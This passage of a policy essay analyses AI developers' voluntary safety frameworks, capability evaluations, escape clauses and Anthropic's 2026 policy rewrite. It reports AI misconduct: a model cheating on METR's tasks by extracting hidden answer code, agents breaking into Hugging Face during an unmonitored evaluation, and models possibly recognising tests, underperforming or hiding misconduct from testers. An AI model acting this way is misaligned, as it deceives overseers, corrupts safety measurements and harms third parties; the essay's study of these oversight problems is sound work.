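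The admission is useful evidence because it doesn't flatter his employer. But it also supports the change he wanted, since the rewrite removed the commitment to pause, and with it much of the reason for the pressure. An outsider cannot check whether the decisions were reasonable, since anyone who gave in to the pressure might still believe they had judged the evidence fairly.

Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. The company had chosen the old policy's targets to make the risk low, without considering whether it could meet them. He compares setting targets to running a race, where trying to beat your own best time makes you faster than trying to beat the world record. He adds that the target should be worth meeting even if circumstances change, because a public goal draws effort away from other work.

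Since the rewrite, Anthropic has published a roadmap of such goals. In February 2026 it promised to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. It expressed moderate confidence in meeting the deadline. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers.

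The early finish shows that the goal was achievable, but it is weaker evidence of whether the goal was ambitious, especially as Anthropic chose the target and judged its own success. A more basic problem with the approach is that a target the company can reach may still leave the risk high. The old policy at least stated what safety would require, whether or not anyone could achieve it.

### Work that nobody measures

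Karnofsky's complaint about security is an instance of a general problem in the economics of incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Such pay may make teachers work harder on the tested skills, but it may also make them spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

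In the simplest version of their model, with one measured task and one unmeasured task, accurate measurement, and a worker who does some of both, the best reward for a little more of the measured task is

value of the measured task − k × value of the unmeasured task

Here k is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose an extra hour on the classifiers reduces risk by an amount worth $1,000, and an hour on general security is worth $800. If each extra classifier hour takes half an hour from general security, the reward should be $600. If general security is worth $1,600 an hour and each extra classifier hour takes three-quarters of an hour from it, the best reward is −$200, so the employer should discourage extra work on the classifiers. If the two tasks help each other, k is negative and the reward should exceed $1,000.

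Their analysis of a builder hired to renovate a house gives a more extreme result. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how carefully he works, and a careless job is worthless. If the builder can move his hours freely between the two, even a small bonus for speed makes him put all his effort into speed. A fixed payment is then best, but only because the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus.

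A gate works like the bonus. It makes a launch depend on safeguards against the listed dangers, so managers have a reason to move people to those safeguards from work that no threshold mentions, such as general security or the search for unlisted dangers. How much this matters depends on k. Karnofsky thinks the experience of building the jailbreak defences will later help with other kinds of misuse, which would make k smaller or even negative in that case. He fears that k was large for security.

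Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who can manipulate the measurement. A stronger incentive then produces more manipulation as well as more real work, and the employer has to balance the two. This gives some theoretical support to Karnofsky's preference for milder consequences, such as embarrassment and poor performance reviews, over a halt to training. But milder consequences may also produce less safety work, and Karnofsky accepts that the new arrangement could be weaker than the old one.

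A spending pledge gives researchers a guaranteed budget, which resembles the fixed payment. They can divide their time according to what they think matters, including problems for which nobody has a test. As with the builder, this works only if they care about the job, and people who choose to work on AI safety usually do. For managers, spending is the measured task and useful research is not measured, so they have a reason to count ordinary product work as safety or to buy whatever is easiest to count. Managers also have no reason to give the researchers any of their own time, because no budget records it. By contrast, Amodei said in 2023 that he had spent 10% to 20% of his working time on the new policy for three months.

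One remedy in the same paper is to put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer could set strict deadlines for the team that builds classifiers and give a separate research team a fixed budget and no launch deadlines. This would protect the researchers' priorities, but executives would still decide how many people each team had, and under a gate they would favour the team holding up a launch.

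The other remedy is for an employer to reduce the reward for competing work instead of paying more for the neglected task. Anthropic did something like this in late 2026, when it postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay allowed the company to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

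The number of issues is a poor measure of how serious they were, and Anthropic counted them itself. But this sounds like the unglamorous work that Karnofsky thought the old policy had crowded out, and Anthropic did it though no capability threshold required it. The delay freed people who would otherwise have been preparing the next model, which suggests that the security work had been short of staff time as well as money.

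## What happens when evaluations cannot settle the question

A capability gate can direct safeguards to dangerous models, and reward a developer for building those safeguards, only if someone can tell which models are dangerous. If testing gets this wrong, a developer may clear a model that has crossed the capability threshold, which exposes the public to the danger. Or it may hold back a model that has not crossed the threshold, which costs money and keeps a useful product from the people who want it.

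With the same tests, a developer can usually reduce one error only by making more of the other. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models really have crossed a threshold, and that testing produces these invented results:

| Test result | Harmless models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below the threshold | 50 | 1 |
| Unclear | 38 | 5 |
| Clearly above the threshold | 2 | 4 |

A developer that holds back only the models clearly above the threshold passes six dangerous models and holds back two harmless ones. A developer that holds back every model it cannot show is below the threshold, as Anthropic's policy required in 2025, passes one dangerous model and holds back 40 harmless ones. The cautious rule holds back five more dangerous models and 38 more harmless ones, or 7.6 harmless models for each additional dangerous one. It is worth adopting if passing a dangerous model does more than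 7.6 times as much damage as holding back a harmless one.

That condition is easy to meet for biological weapons when "holding" a model only means adding safeguards to it, as it did for Claude Opus 4. The same rule is much harder to follow at a threshold that requires halting development, which is why Karnofsky felt pressure to find that models were below the higher thresholds.

### Tests that models have outgrown

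Unclear results become more common as models improve. Most quick tests can only rule a danger out, so a model that passes them may still be harmless. Once every new model passes, the test is "saturated" and no longer distinguishes between them. If saturation moved 45 of the 50 clearly harmless models in the example into the unclear row, the cautious rule would hold 94 of the 100 models. The gate would then work almost like a flat requirement on everyone and lose most of its supposed advantage, selectivity.

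Biology tests reached roughly this point in 2025. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Companies had used such benchmarks to help rule out danger because models scored lower than experts, but models now beat experts on most of them.

Tests of automated AI research are also becoming less able to rule out dangerous capabilities. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The model had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one set of internal tests. It scored 0.613 on another set, made from scaled-down research projects, where the threshold for ruling out this ability was 0.6. That threshold was based on the test designer's judgement.

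Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short. It relied partly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff, none of whom thought the model was likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. They said it could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. The staff know the job, but there were only 16 of them, they all worked for the developer, and their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Anthropic acknowledged that its conclusion was becoming harder to demonstrate with concrete tests.

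### From the screen to the laboratory

A model may answer experts' questions well and still be little help to a novice at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with laboratory work. Righetti was one of the senior authors.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received any laboratory training except in safety. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which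 group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect, which means it does not show that the models were useless. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they actually saw without models, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual approximation, an 80% chance would have required about 315 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

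Other results in the trial favour the models slightly. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3%. That group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they added after the trial, and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The benefit was probably modest and may have been zero.

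Computer-based tests had suggested much larger gains. In Anthropic's planning trial, Claude Opus 4 multiplied novices' scores by 2.53. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related computer tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. Answering correctly is different from completing an experiment, so these ratios are only loosely comparable with those from experiments. But the pattern is what one would expect if knowledge is only part of what novices lack.

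Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn against taking comfort from this because they think safety assessments rely too heavily on "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people supposedly learn only by doing. Their counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One result from the trial supports them. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor and that the researchers had expected to be difficult. But in both groups, far fewer people than expected completed the other core tasks.

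### How hard the testers try

Every score measures the ability that testers drew out of a model, which may be less than the model has. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded a picture of their work to the model. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and they often failed to get correct genetic sequences from them. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using the same models, so the novices were not getting the best available help.

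Righetti cautions that trials may underestimate the danger, because an attacker might do better than the novices in them, either through practice or with tools that other people build months after a model's release. Question-based tests may overestimate it. Experts write the questions in technical language, and an expert can spot a wrong answer that a novice would follow.

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic's Risk Report considers deliberate underperformance very unlikely in its models but admits that it is hard to test for directly in many areas. Anthropic found that a model version that refuses fewer requests, the kind it uses for dangerous-capability tests, was less likely to mention that it was being tested. The company did not take this to mean that the version was worse at recognising tests. So testers cannot treat a model's silence about being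 tested as proof that the result is genuine.

### Three scores for one model

Even when testers have all the data, the result can depend on how they count it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

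METR calculated the result in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, and each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes rewards a different skill from the one the tasks were designed to measure. Excluding them removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

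The estimate in the first row is also less precise than METR's earlier estimates. METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, was 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top was eight times the bottom, even under the standard method.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but the test METR set out to run did not establish it.

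### The grey zone

Karnofsky uses "grey zone" for the range in which a developer can neither make a good case that a risk is low nor convince others that it is high. When he helped design the first gates, he imagined a single line that a developer would reach early enough to avoid imposing much risk, but late enough to have evidence that might persuade governments to act. He now thinks there are two lines, possibly very far apart. Anthropic reached the first when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Nine months later, after a lot of work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

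That work included a randomised trial whose results Karnofsky described as forthcoming. He did not name it, but it was probably the one by Hong and colleagues, because on the day his account appeared, Anthropic wrote that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial and linked to their paper. If so, the results left Anthropic in the grey zone. The trial found no strong sign of danger, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and it tested models from mid-2025. Anthropic called the evidence ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

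A developer that cannot tell whether its model is dangerous can treat it as dangerous, but this does not persuade anyone else. Anthropic had hoped to use the evidence from each threshold to convince other companies and governments to act too, but it found that its own uncertainty made for a weak argument. Karnofsky adds that a company that stopped development on such evidence would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

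The grey zone is a problem partly because of who bears the burden of proof. A medicines regulator can keep a new drug off the market without showing that it is dangerous. If every AI developer had to show that its models were safe, a company in the grey zone would have to add safeguards or wait, but so would its rivals. Karnofsky would support such a system if governments had the will to create it, but he objects to one company accepting the burden alone.

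The width of the grey zone also depends on how much effort goes into measurement, and so far little has. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed only one such trial across seven leading developers, a small planning trial by Anthropic. Righetti puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026 were about 4,700 times that. Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money, since the trial needed the full attention of four people for more than a year.

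Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quick tests are still informative. Between trials, companies would release models on the strength of the quick tests and tighten the safeguards if a trial later revealed a danger. He accepts that this works only when a company can reverse its decision and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It would not work for a model whose weights the developer had published. Trials with novices would also provide little evidence about the higher thresholds, which concern help to experts and state programmes. Trials for those thresholds would be harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult to define.

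### The developer as its own examiner

Under a voluntary gate, the developer runs the tests, judges the results and bears the consequences of an unwelcome answer. This conflict of interest matters most when the evidence is ambiguous and the developer could defend either answer. Clear evidence reduces the problem, because an obviously wrong determination would be embarrassing.

Outside testers have less to lose than the company, and they may have expertise it lacks, like the government institutes that analysed the chemical dangers of Claude Opus 4. An institute that tests many models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can also notice problems common to all of them, as it did when every model it tested tried to cheat. An outsider can also get a company to reconsider its reasoning. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the automated research section in Anthropic's Risk Report,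 one on the text it originally received and one on the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

These testers depend on the developer for access and for permission to publish. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, and access to the model's written reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says that the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not alter its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns the public not to regard the evaluation as formal oversight.

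Testing before release also cannot answer some questions, however extensive it is. METR found it fairly reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported model misconduct, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less misconduct, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide it. To tell whether the model had improved or was hiding its misconduct, an outsider would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

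An incident soon showed how much that access matters. OpenAI's extensive monitoring of the models its own staff used had helped reassure METR. About two weeks after METR's post of 26 June, agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that OpenAI was not monitoring. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models under test. METR's post does not mention this gap in monitoring, and no test of the model itself would have revealed it.

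Safeguards can have gaps of the same kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. An outside tester attacking the customer version would not have found the problem. The public learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it in a later risk report, which counts in favour of such reports. But for eleven months, anyone who relied on the company's determination that Opus 4 needed these classifiers would have overestimated their coverage.

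Anthropic has since provided for outside review. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets rules for selecting reviewers, giving them access and deciding what they must cover. When the company introduced the requirement in February, it applied only in circumstances that Anthropic's models had not yet reached, though pilot reviews had begun. Anthropic appoints the reviewers, and Karnofsky concedes that impartial ones may be hard to find because many of the company's employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might become major donors to them. Williams and Freund welcome the Risk Reports but note that these still depend largely on Anthropic's self-reporting.

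### Volkswagen's emissions tests

A company can meet a performance standard during the test and nowhere else. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to meet the American pollution limit while they were connected to laboratory monitors. Coglianese and Nash explain in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that once the monitors were disconnected, the engines switched to a mode that gave more power and better fuel economy. On the road, the cars emitted more than 40 times the permitted pollution. The deception lasted nearly seven years, and the company eventually faced a judgment of $14.7 billion.

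American regulators had seen much the same thing in the 1990s. Makers of heavy truck engines had to meet an emissions limit at particular speeds and loads, and they designed engines that did. But after some time on the open road, the engines' computers adjusted the fuel mixture and pollution rose. Coglianese and Nash put the excess at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides. The manufacturers denied installing illegal "defeat devices" and settled out of court, according to Coglianese's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* in The Regulatory Review.

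Coglianese and Nash conclude that a performance rule can be only as effective as the test behind it, and that regulators have to keep looking for evasion. Tests can also fail when nobody cheats. Coglianese's essay describes how early American air bags passed crash tests that used dummies the size of an average man, then killed children and smaller adults in minor accidents. A gate could fail the same way, for instance if a developer tested whether a model helped novices but the danger came from an expert using it.

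An AI developer's test is harder to check than Volkswagen's was. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that distinguished a test from a journey, whereas a language model might learn the distinction without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's deception came to light when a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road. Outsiders cannot buy an unreleased model as they can a car. Cars also pollute on every trip, while the catastrophes that capability gates address are so rare that ordinary use may reveal nothing for years. The law prohibited defeat devices, but a developer that chooses a lenient test under its own voluntary policy may not even have broken the policy.

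### Whether spending is easier to measure

An auditor can check a safety budget without predicting what someone might do with a model. The auditor can compare spending with invoices and chip use with logs, both in units that everyone understands. A spending pledge also has no capability threshold, so it still applies if a company finds that its model is harmless. People will still argue about what counts as safety work. Careful drafting can narrow that argument in advance, though it cannot settle whether a model would help a novice make a weapon.

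An auditor checking a safety budget would measure spending, which is further from the harm than a model's capabilities are. Two companies could each prove that they had spent exactly 10% of their budgets on safety, while one had an effective filter and the other had no safeguard that worked. Measuring the spending to within a few percentage points helps little if nobody knows how much it reduced the risk.

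The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, a figure an auditor could verify to the dollar. Its result was much less precise. It estimated that language models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by somewhere between 0.74 and 2.62.

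## Does a developer keep the gate when it becomes costly?

A company can break its own policy even if the test is precise. A voluntary gate is hardest to keep when a model is most dangerous, because the abilities that make a model dangerous tend to make it valuable too. For example, a model that can break into well-defended software is probably also an excellent programmer. More dangerous models also need stronger safeguards, which take longer to build.

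Suppose a developer's first restricted model would earn $10 million a week and needs four weeks of work on safeguards. Keeping the gate costs $40 million. Three years later, its newest model would earn $100 million a week and needs 50 weeks of work on safeguards, so keeping the gate costs $5 billion. If openly abandoning the policy would cost the developer $1 billion in customers, staff and goodwill, it has a commercial reason to keep the gate the first time and drop it the second. Keeping the gate when it costs little is therefore weak evidence that a developer will keep it when it costs much more.

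Competition makes waiting more expensive and less useful. If a rival is about to release a similar model without safeguards, both customers and attackers will go to the rival. Suppose the first unprotected model of its kind adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a second adds a tenth of a point. A developer that holds its model back while the rival releases its own prevents only the tenth of a point. This is the model's marginal risk, and the escape clauses in safety frameworks depend on it.

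### Escape clauses

When METR proposed these policies in 2023, it suggested a clause allowing developers to keep building stronger models if they believed that other companies' progress posed an unacceptable risk and had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. A developer using the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its own work was no longer safe. In the Carnegie Endowment primer's shorter version, a developer might stop keeping its commitments if someone who did not share them was close to building more capable models.

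Anthropic's first policy was stricter than either. According to Williams and Freund, it allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help in the defence. The second version also allowed it to do so if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

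OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025 and announced it in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Fortune (2025) took the clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with Critical capability if a rival had already released a similar one.

| Clause | What activates it | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Others' scaling poses an unacceptable risk, and other remedies have failed | Declare that its own scaling is no longer safe; keep working with governments on limits for everyone |
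| Anthropic, first version, 2023 | An extreme emergency | Not specified in detail |
| Anthropic, second version, 2024 | A rival passes or is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models; press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed; admit the adjustment publicly; judge that it adds little to overall risk; keep its safeguards more protective |

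OpenAI's trigger is the easiest for an outsider to check because a release is a public event, whereas Anthropic's second version required a forecast of what a rival was about to do. But the limits on OpenAI's response are loose. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective. And once one unprotected model is on the market, later developers can each truthfully say that their own models add little risk.

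The clauses have a sensible purpose, because a gate without one could remove the most careful developer from the field without reducing the danger. But they also make the promise weakest in a close race, when a developer is most tempted to break it.

### What Anthropic dropped and kept

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so it never had to invoke its clause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains that promise.

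Williams and Freund list the other changes. Anthropic had required that future models' weights be protected against theft by states, at a level defined by the research organisation RAND. It now recommends this protection to the whole industry instead. It specifies safeguards only for the next level, rather than two levels ahead. It also replaced its two thresholds for automated AI research with one, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

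The lower of the two old thresholds was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In the month of the rewrite, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold. Removing a threshold just as models approach it invites the suspicion that the test results prompted the change. The timing doesn't show that they did, since Karnofsky had started pushing for a rewrite a year earlier.

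Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it was already running. It promised to maintain at least that level for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. For models capable of high-stakes sabotage, it promised to describe their abilities and how it monitors them. Williams and Freund note that it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet these unconditional commitments.

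Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built, which had become much cheaper to run, and withdrew its promise of safeguards that it did not know how to build in time. A commercial calculation and Karnofsky's argument that only achievable targets motivate people would each have led to this choice, so we can't tell from the choice alone which mattered more.

For future safeguards, the old policy started from a high standard that Anthropic could lower if competitors did less, while the new one starts from a lower standard that Anthropic raises if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard that is demonstrably better than its own and costs about as much. When Anthropic goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust now have to approve the risk report.

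Anthropic has since revised the policy, but version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, has the same basic structure. Its recommendations for the industry are at the front, and the company's commitments related to competitors are in an appendix.

### The argument from collective action

Anthropic's main public reason for dropping its promise to pause was that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping alone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases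 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns.

This is usually called a collective-action problem, and a simple game shows its force and limits. In each cell, the first number is the developer's gain and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
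| Developer continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a joint pause (3 each) to a race (1 each). If one developer credibly promises to pause if and only if its rival does, the rival gets 3 by pausing and 1 by continuing, so it pauses.

Suppose instead that the rival is slightly behind and would gain 3 from a race but only 2 from a joint pause, because a pause would keep it in second place. The conditional promise then no longer works, and only a binding rule would stop the rival.

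Karnofsky thinks the second situation is closer to reality. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders, which he doesn't name, would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he is right, Anthropic's old promise could not have persuaded those companies to stop. The conditional promise in the new policy, which he describes as a statement of intentions with small effects, would not persuade them either. The argument therefore supports regulation more than it supports any particular wording of a company's policy. Williams and Freund make much the same point when they say that Anthropic's efforts to get stronger rules fell short of what its own reasoning called for.

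In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation but still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The sharpest criticism came from people who had believed Anthropic would follow its old policy. Mowshowitz collects much of it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect the models from state-backed hackers.

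When someone complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied in writing that this was a lazy misreading. He quoted the policy's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company could not meet its safety procedures. He also predicted a substantial chance that the policy would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether it would, and the probability had fallen to about zero after the rewrite.

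Hubinger replies that he had claimed only that the lines were clear, not that they were fixed. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Karnofsky, who joined the company after it made the original commitments, says he never saw a voluntary pause as the goal of such policies and hoped they would lead to regulation. He accepts that people could easily think Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

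The second version of Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. This escape clause gives Anthropic a further defence, since its promise had always been conditional on competitors. But the rewrite went further than the clause allowed. Anthropic did not claim that the condition had been met, and Mowshowitz points out that under the new policy Anthropic may be the first to cross a threshold, when its marginal risk is not small.

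So the charge is fair in a limited sense. Anthropic withdrew something it had called a commitment, in circumstances its own exception did not cover, after its staff had encouraged outsiders to rely on it. Some of those outsiders had treated the policy as a reason to accept Anthropic's race with other developers. But Anthropic did not breach a contract or secretly ignore its rules, and it changed them through a process it had always said it might use.

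The critics are closer to Anthropic on whether the change was wise than the headlines suggest. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should still be held to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz prefers an open retreat now to a quiet one later. He expects Anthropic to use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse in nearly every case, and has promised to admit his mistake if the company ever makes a long and costly pause.

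Williams and Freund, writing in their own names on GovAI's blog, began with a rather negative view and ended with a more positive one. In their analysis, if Anthropic could not build the required safeguards, it could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, because under the escape clause the company would have benefited from arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They expect that disclosing a high risk in a report will alarm people less than a pause would. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example when they weaken their own policies but won't copy its new reports.

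Their comparison depends on a prediction that Anthropic would not have paused. If there was even a modest chance of a pause, the old promise was worth more than they estimate. Changing the promise removed that chance before anyone could see whether Anthropic would pause.

### A second condition for GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also leave the wording of its commitment unchanged but interpret it narrowly. Critics accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex, in the same month as Anthropic's rewrite. They said that High capability in cybersecurity was enough to require safeguards against misalignment, while OpenAI said the safeguards were required only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy.

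On the critics' reading, one test result activates the safeguards, while on OpenAI's a model has to cross two thresholds. Having to measure the second adds another grey zone. OpenAI also placed the burden of proof differently from Anthropic. By pointing out that the model had not demonstrated autonomy, OpenAI treated missing evidence as a reason not to act, whereas Anthropic had activated safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule the danger out.

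OpenAI's condition is reasonable in itself. A model that loses track of a task after an hour is less likely to carry out a harmful plan than one that can work for days, and a company writing the rule from scratch might well include both conditions. But OpenAI explained its reading in response to a complaint about a model it had already launched, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the condition had shaped the decision to launch or only justified it afterward.

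Vague wording made this easier. When the framework appeared in 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards did not say how much assurance OpenAI needed, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". A developer with a precise rule has to comply or announce a change, as Anthropic did, but one with a vague rule can reduce its obligation without revising the text, and critics then have to argue about what the text meant.

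### Astra crosses the Critical threshold

The best test of whether a developer will accept a result that goes against its interests was OpenAI's Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in the model. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

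OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra had reached the threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI reserved the full cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers.

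OpenAI's response is evidence in favour of the gate. The company reached an unwelcome conclusion about its own flagship product before anyone outside could have proved it, and restricted the part of the product that the threshold concerned. A company that cared only about avoiding costs could have interpreted the ambiguous wording in a way that kept Astra at High.

The restrictions were still much milder than a halt. Customers could soon use Astra for most other work, as they could Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The framework also hadn't specified the safeguards for Critical capability, and until OpenAI specified them, it was supposed to stop developing any model that reached that level. OpenAI described them in the same announcement that declared Astra Critical, so it was deciding how demanding the gate should be when it already had a finished product that needed to pass it.

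The order of events also let OpenAI resume training without an obvious breach of its framework. It had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and restarted it on 28 August, four days before the formal determination. A rule that treated an unclear result as a crossing would have required OpenAI to halt from 7 August at the latest until the safeguards were specified, but its framework has no such general rule.

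### What the threshold caused and what the incidents caused

The threshold probably doesn't account for everything OpenAI held back that summer and autumn. The Hugging Face attack in July came less than four weeks before the first announcement about Astra, and further incidents followed. The table separates the main decisions by what appears to have prompted them.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | Decision | Main cause |
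|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Pause internal Astra work that lacked stronger controls | The threshold, since OpenAI could not rule out Critical |
| 18 August | Pause training aimed at deployment for two weeks; keep the largest planned run on hold | Mixed: OpenAI was responding to Hugging Face and preparing for Astra |
| 1–3 September | Declare Astra Critical; restrict its cybersecurity abilities | The threshold |
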